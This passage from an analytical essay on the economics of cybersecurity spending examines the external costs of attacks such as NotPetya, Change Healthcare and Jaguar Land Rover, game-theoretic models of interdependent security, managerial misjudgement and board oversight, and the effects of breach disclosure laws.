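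They estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. If all of it were external, k would be about 4 and the social optimum in the worked example would be about $1.6 million. The evidence that customers lost money is much stronger than the evidence for the dollar figure. Using the paper's summary statistics, 1.3% of the customers' operating profits is almost exactly $7.3 billion, but the measured effect was 1.3% of their assets, which would be more than $100 billion. That is surely too high, because the regression appears to give small and very large customers equal weight, and a supplier's outage probably costs a very large customer a smaller share of its assets. The true multiple could be well above or below four.

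The comparison group also includes the customers' competitors. If they picked up sales that the customers lost, the method overstates the damage by counting those sales twice, once as the customers' loss and again as the competitors' gain. On the other hand, the figures could understate the total because they leave out Ukrainian firms, hospitals, government agencies and companies without public accounts.

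The firms that NotPetya hit also bore some of the cost themselves, because they lost customers. In 2018, their customers were more likely than comparable firms to end relationships with suppliers in the affected industries, mainly because they dropped the supplier that had failed them. The risk of losing customers gives a shipping company some reason to protect them, although a customer with few alternatives cannot easily leave.

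NotPetya is also a poor guide to ordinary breaches. Crosignani and colleagues call it the most damaging cyberattack in history to that point, and note that most attacks do not stop a company from operating. A firm setting its budget needs the average ratio across all the attacks it might suffer, which is likely to be lower than the ratio in the most famous ones.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between health insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies they pay. In February 2024 a ransomware attack forced it to disconnect its systems, and many of those claims and payments stopped for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later put the attack's total cost to the company that year at about $3.1 billion. It estimated that the attack had exposed the data of about 190 million people.

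The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. The association represents hospitals and was asking the government to help them, so it had a reason to stress the damage. Its survey also does not show the hospitals' final losses.

Much of the money missing from hospitals' accounts was delayed rather than lost. If an insurer pays a hospital $10 million two months late, and the hospital has to borrow that amount at 9% in the meantime, the delay costs the hospital $150,000 in interest. The insurer earns interest on the money until it pays, so part of the hospital's cost is a transfer to the insurer. UnitedHealth also lent providers about $9 billion without interest, which shifted some of the cost back to the company. Counting the delayed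 payments as an external cost would therefore make k far too large.

The real external costs were the hours staff spent submitting claims by hand, treatment that patients received late or not at all, and any fraud or distress that resulted from the stolen records. These are much harder to price than a missing payment, and a reliable estimate of k for this attack would have to include all of them.

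Costs to others may not be needed to explain the failure. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Company policy required one, and adding it would have cost very little compared with $3.1 billion, so the lapse looks like a mismanagement shortfall.

### Jaguar Land Rover

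An attack in late August 2025 stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which grades cyber events in Britain by their cost, estimated the national loss at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). More than 5,000 British organisations lost money. Unlike NotPetya, this attack had a single primary victim, and the others lost money because JLR stopped buying parts and delivering cars. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff.

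The losses here spread to suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the suppliers of NotPetya's victims, and explained that those suppliers could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else. A company that makes sunroofs for one carmaker's models probably can't do either when the production line stops.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that each week without production cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. Five weeks at that rate come to £540 million. The Centre then assumed that production would recover steadily from 8 October to early January, which adds roughly £690 million before subtracting any production made up later. More than half of this part of the loss was therefore a forecast, because the estimate used information available on 17 October, when the recovery had barely begun. If production had instead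 recovered steadily by mid-November, the £690 million would have been about £300 million.

The external share of the total is even less certain. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* puts more than half of the £1.9 billion on JLR itself, which would make k less than 1. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, gives JLR's own loss as about $350 million out of $2.5 billion, which would make k about 6. Under the square-root rule, the social optimum would be at most about 1.4 times the private one in the first case and 2.7 times in the second. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's weekly figures fit the first split much better, and the $350 million may cover only some of JLR's costs.

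The £1.9 billion also includes transfers, because it adds up the losses of the organisations that the shutdown affected without subtracting what others gained. If a buyer gave up waiting for a Range Rover and bought another make, JLR's lost profit counts in full. Much of the other carmakers' gain may have gone abroad, however, where it would not offset Britain's loss. Wages and rent paid for idle factories are a real loss, except where later overtime made up the output. The Cyber Monitoring Centre allowed for three months of production at 120% of the usual rate. It left out JLR's foreign factories and suppliers, so the worldwide cost was probably higher.

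According to InternetUA, British and American investigators have concluded that a Russian group carried out the attack, but they have not determined whether the Kremlin ordered or tolerated it. The hackers never demanded a ransom, and British investigators lean towards thinking they wanted to cause as much economic damage as possible. If so, imposing costs on others was part of their aim. The Gordon-Loeb model treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but attackers with this aim would choose companies whose failure hurts many others.

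### The loan guarantee

On 28 September 2025 the British government announced that it would guarantee a commercial loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion, so that the company could support its suppliers. JLR's supply chain accounts for around 120,000 jobs, in addition to the company's own 34,000, according to UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. JLR had asked for the guarantee, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025). UK Government's *Government supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee* (2025) records that UK Export Finance issued it on a minister's instruction, because the loan fell outside the risks the agency normally accepts.

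The £1.5 billion is a bank loan that JLR has to repay over five years, so it should not be added to the £1.9 billion cost of the attack. Guarantees of this type typically cover up to 80% of the lender's risk, which would limit taxpayers' exposure to about £1.2 billion of the principal. If JLR had, say, a 5% chance of defaulting and the lender recovered nothing, the expected cost to the public would be £60 million, less any fee JLR paid for the guarantee.

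JLR also took on some of its suppliers' financial burden. City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover to bailout suppliers after state ‘rescue’ stalls* reported that JLR was preparing to put up to £500 million into its supply chain, and JLR (2025) announced a scheme to pay suppliers early as production restarted. Such support gets money to suppliers sooner, but it doesn't replace the orders they lost during the shutdown.

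The guarantee may matter more for what other companies expect next time. In RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025), the security researcher Jamie MacColl warned that firms might now see no need to buy cyber insurance or invest in security. Taxpayers would then bear some of the firms' losses, as the British banks' customers did. Suppose the firm in the worked example expected the state to absorb a fifth of its loss, which is much more generous than a loan it must repay. Its private optimum would fall from $675,000 to about $593,000. If other people's losses equaled the firm's original loss, the social optimum would stay at $995,000, so the externality shortfall would grow from $320,000 to about $400,000.

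## When one firm's security depends on another's

Adding external costs to the Gordon-Loeb model raises the loss at stake, but the probability of a breach still depends only on the firm's own spending. In practice, that probability often depends on other firms too. NotPetya, for instance, reached its victims through another company's software. Economists call this interdependent security, and it can lead firms to spend too little or too much, depending mainly on how attackers choose their targets.

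### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways that several parties' efforts can combine to protect something they share, using a walled city as the example. Security depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from everyone's combined work, on the weakest link if attackers climb over the lowest stretch, and on the best effort if the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Computing has similar cases. Bug reports on a shared program add up, an intruder can enter a joint network through its most careless member, and a second fix for a flaw adds nothing once one firm has published a working one.

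Suppose the firm in the worked example, which could lose $10 million, shares a system with a smaller firm that could lose $2.5 million. The breach function is the same as before, but its input is now the two firms' combined spending, the lower of the two amounts, or the higher.

| What counts | What the firms spend | Breach probability | Best spending for the two together | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
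| Total effort | Larger firm $675,000, smaller firm nothing | 7.7% | $766,000 in total | 6.9% |
| Weakest link | At most $287,000 each | 15.5% or more | $512,000 each | 9.8% |
| Best effort | Larger firm $675,000, smaller firm nothing | 7.7% | $766,000 by one firm | 6.9% |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, the smaller firm would pay for only $287,000 of protection if it were alone. It already gets $675,000 of protection free from the larger firm, so it spends nothing. Varian shows that the firm with the most to gain per dollar pays for all the protection and the others free ride. Total spending is too low because the larger firm ignores the smaller one's losses. The protection may also cost more than it needs to, if the free rider could have provided it for less.

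In the weakest-link case, neither firm can leave the work to the other. The smaller firm stops at $287,000, and the larger firm gains nothing by going beyond that, so the firm with less at stake determines the security of both. Any lower level, including zero, is also stable because neither firm benefits from exceeding the other. Varian considers the highest stable level the likely outcome because both firms prefer it. If the firms were identical, that level would also be the social optimum.

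In the best-effort case, one firm again does all the work. Varian expects it to be the firm with the most to gain per dollar, but this holds only if the firms differ enough. If they are similar, either could end up doing the work, because the other would have to match its entire effort before adding any security.

These differences affect which legal remedy works. When security depends on total effort, a court can make the firm that can protect the system most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. The compensated firms then have no reason to spend anything, which does no harm because their effort wasn't needed. In the weakest-link case their effort is needed, so full compensation would undermine security. Varian recommends a negligence rule for that case, under which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall short of it pay.

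### Two firms that can infect each other

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when other firms may not. Their main example is airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and was transferred at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer.

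In the two-firm version of the game, each firm either buys protection at cost c or goes unprotected. An attacker breaches an unprotected firm directly with probability p. An unprotected partner passes on a breach with probability q. Protection eliminates the direct risk but not the risk from the partner. Suppose p and q are both 0.2, a breach costs the victim $100,000 and protection costs $18,000. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

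| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | $18,000 | $38,000 |
| Firm does not protect | $20,000 | $36,000 |

If both firms protect, each pays $18,000 and faces no risk. Dropping protection would save a firm $18,000 but expose it to a 20% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $20,000, so both stay protected. If neither protects, each firm has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of escaping both kinds of breach, and its expected loss is $36,000. A firm that bought protection alone would pay $18,000 and still face an expected loss of $20,000 from its partner, for a total of $38,000, so neither buys it. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice, but going without protection costs each firm twice as much.

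Protection is worth less to a firm with an unprotected partner because the firm may be breached through the partner anyway. If the partner is protected, the firm's own protection saves it pL, or $20,000. If the partner is unprotected, protection helps only in the 80% of cases where no breach comes through the partner, so it saves pL(1 − q), or $16,000. When protection costs between these two amounts, it is stable for both firms to protect themselves and also stable for neither to do so.

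This depends on Kunreuther and Heal's explicit assumption that two breaches do no more damage than one. The assumption fits a plane crash or the theft of a secret. If a second breach cost another $100,000, protection would save each firm $20,000 whatever the other did, so both would buy it.

| Cost of protection | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below $16,000 | Both protect, whatever the other does |
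| $16,000 to $20,000 | Both protect or neither does |
| $20,000 to $36,000 | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did |
| Above $36,000 | Neither protects, and protection would not be worth its cost |

In the third row, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by leaving itself exposed, even if the other protects itself. The second row is a coordination problem. A manager there who leaves the firm exposed because its partner is exposed chooses correctly, since protecting alone would cost the firm $2,000 more.

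### How a rule or a lead firm tips the outcome

If protection costs $18,000, a rule requiring both firms to protect themselves would leave each $18,000 better off. Each should welcome the rule, provided that it also binds the other. A fine of just over $2,000 for going unprotected would also work, because it would make protection the cheaper choice even if the other firm were unprotected. Neither firm would then pay the fine. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect but cost the government money, although subsidising one firm is enough, since the other will then choose to protect itself too.

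One firm can also lead by protecting itself first, where its partner can see it. The partner's best reply is then to protect itself too. The leader loses $2,000 if the partner doesn't follow and gains $18,000 if it does, so leading is worthwhile if the chance of the partner following is above 10%. Varian similarly finds that moving in turn leads to the best stable outcome in the weakest-link case. In the total-effort case, however, a firm that moves first can commit itself to doing nothing, so security may be worse than if both had moved at once.

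A leader cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma by protecting itself first. If protection cost $25,000, its partner would still rather bear the $20,000 risk than pay. A rule requiring protection would help, as would a large enough fine for going without it.

Leading also becomes harder as the group grows. Kunreuther and Heal extend the game to computer networks in which any unprotected member can infect all the others. With the same figures and ten firms, each firm's expected loss is about $89,000 if nobody protects, but a firm that protects itself alone reduces its loss by only about $2,700. If protection costs $18,000, a firm stays unprotected if even one of its partners is unprotected, so nine firms would have to protect themselves before the tenth followed. If protection cost $9,000, six would be enough for the rest to follow.

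Heal and Kunreuther's later, more general *Interdependent Security* shows that the smallest group of firms able to tip the outcome is also the cheapest to persuade. A National Academies appendix based on their work notes that one firm's switch can sometimes lead all the others to switch. This seems most likely when one firm creates much of the others' risk, as with a supplier whose software they all use.

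Firms can also coordinate without a government. Airlines could refuse bags from any airline that does not screen them, and an industry association could require its members to do so. An insurer that covers both firms in the example could require protection from both, saving $72,000 in expected claims for $36,000 of spending. Separate insurers would achieve less, because each would save only $16,000 if its own client bought protection, too little to fund a discount that covers the cost. Making firms liable for the breaches they pass on is attractive in theory, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that tracing the source is slow and expensive, as it was after Lockerbie, when it took months of forensic work.

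### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

In the two-firm game, a firm's protection never makes an attack on its partner more likely. That assumption is reasonable for a virus that spreads blindly, but not for a thief who can compare targets. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who sees an alarm sign and tries another house, so the alarm raises the neighbours' risk. LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars sold in the United States, has the opposite effect because thieves cannot tell which cars carry it, which makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that in high-crime areas an additional device produced social benefits of up to 15 times its cost, while buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

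Firms can overspend on visible protection when it diverts attackers to other firms. In a hypothetical case, an intruder will break into one of ten identical firms and do $100,000 of damage, so each firm's expected loss is $10,000. A visible defence costs $5,000 and sends the intruder to an undefended firm, if there is one. Every firm buys it, because the last one without it would be certain to suffer the break-in. Together the firms spend $50,000, which prevents $100,000 of damage if the intruder gives up but prevents nothing if the intruder breaks into a defended firm anyway.

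Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, compare the two kinds of attacker in one model. Each firm in a network chooses its chance of being immune to an infection, and a higher chance costs more. An attacker infects one firm, and the infection spreads along the network's links until it reaches immune firms. If the attacker strikes at random and all firms have the same costs and equivalent positions in the network, the firms spend too little, because each ignores the protection it gives the others.

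Real networks are less even, and some firms are what Acemoglu and colleagues call gatekeepers, because an infection must pass through them to spread from one part of the network to another. Society benefits most from extra spending by these firms. A firm behind a gatekeeper is already partly shielded and tends to spend less. When security spending is low throughout the network, every firm spends less than would be best for society, and the gap is largest for the firm that lies between the most other firms.

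Firms can spend too much on security, rather than too little, when the attacker sees each firm's defences and picks the target that will spread the most damage. A firm's spending still protects its neighbours from infection, but it also makes them more likely targets. In an example with two linked firms, Acemoglu and colleagues find that each chooses a 66% chance of immunity when 63% would be best for both. With the same costs and a random attacker, each would choose about 59%, which is modestly below the best level for both.

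*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies this reasoning to firms and attackers that both invest in AI. The attacker goes after the firm that offers the highest expected gain, which is the target's value multiplied by the chance of getting in. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend until another firm looks more attractive. Bono argues that firms collectively spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection, where they pool warning signs so that an attack on one firm helps others recognise the next. A firm that contributes its data pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

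Bono does not prove either claim, because the formal model has only one defender. What the model does show is how much a defender can gain by linking its own warning signs. Suppose an organisation has N places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and must divide a fixed capacity for analysing alerts among them. Let γ be the extent to which a signal in one place helps detection in another, from 0 to 1. Before either side has invested in AI, the effect of a little attacking AI relative to a little defensive AI is proportional to

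N/[1 + γ(N − 1)]

With ten places to attack and no links between them, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one. If γ, the strength of the links, is 0.1, the multiple falls to about 5.3, and if γ is 1, the number of places no longer affects the advantage. Links between organisations would plausibly help in a similar way, but this is an inference by analogy. If Bono is right about both kinds of spending, a firm's total security budget could be too high while its contribution to shared detection is far too low.

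### Which effect is stronger

Whether firms invest too little or too much in security depends heavily on how easily attackers can target particular firms. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, attacks become harder the more the attacker concentrates them on particular firms, for instance because it must learn how well each one has defended itself. In networks where all firms are interchangeable, firms always underinvest if targeting is hard enough, because the attacker strikes almost at random. They can overinvest only if precise targeting is easy. Visible defences should therefore divert more attacks to other firms than hidden ones do.

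It also matters whether discouraged attackers quit or move on to other targets. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) presents a model in which the number of attackers depends on the profits available. When firms in the model spend more on security, attacks become less profitable, fewer people attack, and even firms that spent nothing are safer. Massacci and colleagues think this response is stronger among online attackers than among burglars, because a programmer can switch between malicious and legitimate work without changing career. Insurance has the opposite effect in the model, because it reduces firms' total security spending and so attracts more attackers.

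Massacci and colleagues match attackers to firms at random, so one firm's security can't divert attackers to another. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for that, but they assume that one attack will always take place, so better security can't deter it. Which model fits better depends on the attacker. If firms become harder to attack, a criminal who can earn nearly as much in an honest job may quit, while a group with a fixed number of staff and orders to steal something will probably look for another victim.

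The further a breach can spread, the stronger the case that firms spend too little. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find that firms whose AI systems can infect one another do too little prevention, and that the shortfall is proportional to how far a breach can spread. Suppliers are an extreme case. Bono points out that a compromise like the one at SolarWinds, a maker of network software, passes automatically to the supplier's customers. Shared detection cannot stop the breach from reaching those customers, though it may help them catch the intruder afterwards.

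Competition for customers can also push spending either way. *The economics of cyber risk*, a survey by Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025), describes a model by Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor in which the direction depends on how firms earn money. In the model, firms that charge their users provide too little security because better security intensifies price competition, while firms funded by advertising provide too much because security helps them stand out from rivals. This is theory, like most of the work on free riding and displacement that the survey covers. The LoJack estimate is a rare measurement of how protection affects others.

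Displacement also requires a second target that would satisfy the attacker. When one firm holds a very large prize, Bono expects an attacker such as a state to switch to simpler methods rather than leave. One AI developer's defences could push a state's attack onto another developer if the state would accept a leading model from any of several, but not if it wants a secret that only one company holds.

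## Why firms may misjudge their own interest

The arguments about external costs and interdependent security assume that each firm knows its own interest and acts on it. But a firm may spend more or less than is best for itself because its managers misread the risk, cannot tell which protection works, or have interests of their own. If it spends too little for these reasons, the gap is a mismanagement shortfall. These problems can just as easily cause overspending, so anyone who blames them for low spending has to explain why they would reduce spending rather than increase it.

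### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Moore retells the argument in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they might offer the average value, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market and the price falls to about $1,000.

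Ross Anderson applied this to software in 2001. Every vendor says its product is secure. Buyers cannot check, so they refuse to pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to provide it. Suppose a good monitoring product saves a firm $300,000 a year in expected losses and costs its maker $200,000 a year to supply, while a bad one saves $50,000 and costs $20,000. If half the products are good, a firm that cannot tell them apart would pay at most $175,000 a year, the average saving. The maker of the good product cannot cover its costs and leaves the market, although the firm would have paid $250,000 for a product it knew was good.

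The firm in this example has made no mistake. The market offers it only poor protection, so each dollar buys less security. In the Gordon-Loeb model, that can either raise or lower optimal spending. Poor information means that firms are probably buying the wrong defences, but Moore warns that it doesn't show whether their total spending is too low or too high.

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers. Of these, 85% said they had all the information they needed to choose between security products. Most used reports from the research firm Gartner to draw up a shortlist, and many larger firms then tested the shortlisted products side by side. The executives most often named the opinions of other security chiefs as their most valuable information.

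These answers count against the lemons argument, which depends on buyers knowing that they cannot judge quality, but they are weaker evidence that the executives choose well. A trial shows how easily staff can run a product, but not how it would fare against an attacker who has studied it. Firms too small to run trials are probably more like Akerlof's car buyers. The executives were also less sure about threats than about products. Only 45% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether they had enough information to manage risk and set priorities.

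### Breaches that did not happen

A firm can learn very little from its own record about whether it spends enough on security, because a year without a breach could mean either that its defences worked or that nobody attacked. The pharmacy from the first example has a 12% chance of a breach each year if it spends $30,000, and an 8% chance at its private optimum of $60,000. Its chance of going five years without a breach is 53% at the lower level of spending and 66% at the higher one. Suppose the owner doesn't know whether the annual risk is 12% or 8% and considers the two equally likely. After five years without a breach, the owner should be only 56% confident that it is 8%.

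A firm may also have been breached in a year when it noticed no attack. In 2014, criminals copied 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot over several months, and the company apparently learned of it only when a journalist broke the story. Moore points out that industrial espionage is even harder to notice, because the victim can still use a file after someone else has read it.

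If managers treat a lack of security incidents as proof of safety, they will let spending fall until something goes wrong. Five of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed felt that senior management gave them too little support. Their firms had suffered no recent security problems and saw no need to do more than the rules required. These cases fit that explanation, but five firms is a small sample, and some may have been right that they didn't need to do more.

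### Managers who do not bear the loss

An executive may expect to leave before an investment in security pays off. Suppose $60,000 of equipment would lower a firm's expected loss by $20,000 a year for five years. Ignoring interest, the firm would spend $60,000 to avoid $100,000 in expected losses. But if an executive's bonus depends on profit and the executive will leave in two years, the bonus will reflect the whole cost and only $40,000 of the benefit.

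This applies only to protection that lasts. If the equipment wore out within a year, its costs and benefits would fall in the same year, and the executive's departure date would make no difference. The exception is a breach discovered after the executive leaves, because the successor then takes the blame.

Rare, large losses also distort decisions because firms can punish an executive only so much. Suppose the pharmacy's manager receives a bonus of 10% of profit. Skipping the second $30,000 block of security adds $3,000 to the bonus but raises the chance of a $1 million breach by four percentage points. If the manager bore 10% of that loss, the expected penalty would be $4,000, and the manager would buy the security. But if the manager can lose at most a $50,000 bonus, the expected penalty is only $2,000, so the manager gains by skipping it.

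A security chief may have the opposite incentive, to ask for too much money, if they would lose their job after a breach but do not pay for the defences. Spending then depends on who sets the budget. Kroll, a consultancy that sells security services, reports that the chief executive has the final say over security budgets in 48% of the businesses it surveyed. The effect of such incentives on spending is hard to test, because most studies of budgets rely on executives' own accounts of their reasons, and few executives would admit to underspending because they expected to leave before a breach.

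### Executives who get the money they ask for

Moore and colleagues found few complaints from security chiefs about rejected budgets, which one would expect to be common if firms were underfunding security by mistake. About 88% of the executives said their budgets had grown, and nobody reported a cut. Most said getting money was not a challenge. About 40% had met some resistance, often because senior managers doubted that the security team could hire enough people to carry out its plans. Yet slightly more than half of those asked thought their firm was spending too little.

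These answers are compatible if "too little" meant too little to keep attackers out. A security chief may believe that without having worked out whether the extra protection would be worth its cost. A shortage of skilled staff could also explain both answers, since a larger budget achieves less when there is nobody to hire. Some of that shortage was due to pay, however. One executive lost a candidate to an employer offering $30,000 more.

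The sample probably makes firms in general look better than they are. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and identified most of the participants, who came mainly from large organisations. Many of the interviews took place soon after a widely reported breach at the health insurer Anthem. One executive, whose budget had nearly doubled, called the period "a unique time in the field because of the hype".

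Managers outside the security department describe tighter limits. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States, found that limited resources were still a barrier. One manager thought better protection would be worthwhile but that its cost would put the board off. Large firms were more likely than small ones to regard security as an investment rather than a necessary expense. But IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on answers from 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, reports that even at these firms, budgets grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

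### Compliance lists and other firms' budgets

Few of the executives in the 2015 interviews tried to calculate anything like a private optimum. Only a handful used return on investment to set priorities, and one in healthcare called the idea a fallacy in security. When Moore and colleagues asked what drove their spending, the executives most often chose compliance and reducing perceived risk. They prioritised threats mainly by using industry best practice and frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and controls. One organisation regularly ignored the top ten risks in its framework's ranking and worked on the eleventh, because its security team thought that one mattered most.

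A shared standard leads firms with different needs to spend similar amounts. Suppose three firms each spend $300,000, just enough to satisfy a compliance list. They have the same vulnerability and breach function as the firm in the worked example but different potential losses.

| Potential loss | Private optimum | Error from spending $300,000 | What the error costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $145,000 | $155,000 too much | $60,000 |
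| $10 million | $675,000 | $375,000 too little | $350,000 |
| $40 million | $1,450,000 | $1,150,000 too little | $3,300,000 |

The list makes the smallest firm waste some money and leaves the largest one badly exposed. It does little harm to firms that treat compliance as a minimum and then consider their own risks. Several executives worked this way, and the most effective ones tended not to rely on compliance alone when asking for more money. Of the four who said upper management did not support them, three relied mainly on compliance arguments to get funding.

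Copying other firms has the same weakness, although it makes sense when those firms know more. The executives did not seem to think their peers knew more. While 46% believed their own organisation spent about the right amount, only 7% said so of their peers, and 64% said their peers spent too little. Their firms cannot all be better than average, but a firm that believed its peers underspent would not use their budgets as a guide. Few executives said they followed their peers, although their most common answer, "industry best practice", may often mean the same thing.

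### Spending after an attack

Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that firms that lag in security tend to raise their spending sharply after a successful attack. They suggest that this pattern may reflect inertia, or a reasonable bet that attackers will not bother with the firm. A breach also gives a firm new information, so some increase is justified even if the firm was managing its risk well.

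A simple calculation shows how large an increase in spending the information from a breach justifies. Suppose a firm does not know whether its yearly chance of a breach is 5% or 20%, and considers both equally likely. Its best estimate is 12.5%. After a breach, it should be 80% confident that the higher figure is right, so its estimate rises by 36%, to 17%. In the worked example, a 36% increase in expected loss raises optimal spending by about 19%. A firm that doubles its budget after one breach was therefore probably spending too little before, or is spending too much now. The exception is a breach that reveals a specific weak point the firm can repair cheaply, as in Böhme and Moore's model.

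Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches*, finds that after a breach at a similar company, unaffected firms have fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls. Managers may be learning something useful from the breach, or they may be fixing faults they could have found earlier.

Firms often respond only slightly to their own breaches. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared breached firms' job advertisements, before and after the breach, with those of firms that had not been breached. Breached firms became only two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and their likelihood of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff rose by a similar amount. When a breach drew heavy press coverage and many web searches, hiring shifted towards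 security. The full response may have been larger, because job advertisements don't capture work given to contractors or existing staff.

### What boards can judge

Boards now hear about security regularly, but many directors cannot judge what they hear. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants. It also found that, of 1,000 randomly chosen American listed companies, fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all 1,000 disclosed directors with financial expertise.

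Directors without expertise often asked whether an attack in the news could happen to their company, or tried to keep pace with other boards. Some relied on the security chief, whose work they were overseeing, to teach them how to oversee it. All five expert directors who discussed this, and 12 of 13 executives and consultants, thought that expertise substantially affected the questions directors asked. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed. The experts have an interest in saying that expertise matters, but the study includes a case that supports them. One expert director pressed for an independent review, and the company's security chief later said that without that pressure the company would not have done the review or begun to measure how mature its defences were.

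A board that cannot assess a security budget request may approve it without noticing that it is too low. The request could be too low perhaps because the security chief asks only for what the team can absorb. Executives getting the money they ask for is therefore weak evidence that a firm has reached its private optimum.

More recent figures suggest that boards are still better informed about rules than about threats. Content Engine's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* describes a 2026 survey in which 95% of security chiefs gave their boards regular updates. In the survey, 82% of directors rated reporting on regulatory trends as satisfactory or better, but only 47% said the same of how security chiefs explained the impact of new threats.

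Boards may also base each year's budget on the last. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark* (2026), a survey of 201 security chiefs, found that budgets grew by small amounts in 2025. Small increases suit a firm that already spends close to its optimum, but they would leave a firm far below it underspending for years. If the firm in the worked example spent $300,000 and raised that by 5% a year, it would need about 17 years to reach $675,000.

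### Disclosure laws

Laws that require firms to disclose breaches could correct misjudgement by showing managers how often breaches happen and what they cost. They could also increase the amount that is in a firm's interest to spend on security, because a firm that has to admit a breach may lose customers or face lawsuits. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018.

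*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested whether California's breach disclosure law made firms more careful. When a browser requests a page, the web server usually replies with the name and version of its software. The study used replies from the servers of 213,810 American companies, saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages. These replies show how old each company's server software was, and so how promptly the company installed updates. Updates are usually free, but they take staff time and can break a website.

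The test compared California firms with firms in other states before and after the law. It covered only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, because a restaurant in Ohio is unlikely to hold Californians' data, so had no reason to respond. Among users of Apache, a free web server, the law made California firms' software ten days to two weeks newer than it would otherwise have been, or 1.7% to 2.7% of its average age of about a year and a half. For firms with more than 250 employees, the effect was about a month and a half. Murciano-Goroff found no significant effect among users of Microsoft's server, but that server reveals only major versions, so the test would have missed smaller updates.

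The likely effect on security is smaller still. In data from 2005 to 2018, companies with older server software were more likely to be hacked. For a typical busy healthcare website, the yearly probability was about 1.0% with software a month old and 1.4% with software a year old. Murciano-Goroff's formula relates risk to the logarithm of the software's age, so software that is 2.7% newer would have only about 0.5% lower odds of being hacked. The paper also states that each extra month of age raises the odds by 18.5%, which does not fit that formula. Neglect also remained common. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, found that 57% of more than 150,000 American organisations used server software with severe known flaws between 2000 and 2018.

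Firms may have responded to the laws in ways other than updating their servers. Many of the laws exempt encrypted data, and Murciano-Goroff cites an earlier study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, which found that hospitals in states with disclosure laws encrypted more of their data. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that firms became more likely to increase their security investment after the laws passed, and that investors then demanded a lower return on the firms' shares, which suggests that investors saw less risk.

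Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall, along with more appointments of executives who specialise in IT, but other studies have found no fall. Breach counts are hard to compare over time because the laws lead firms to disclose breaches they would once have hidden.

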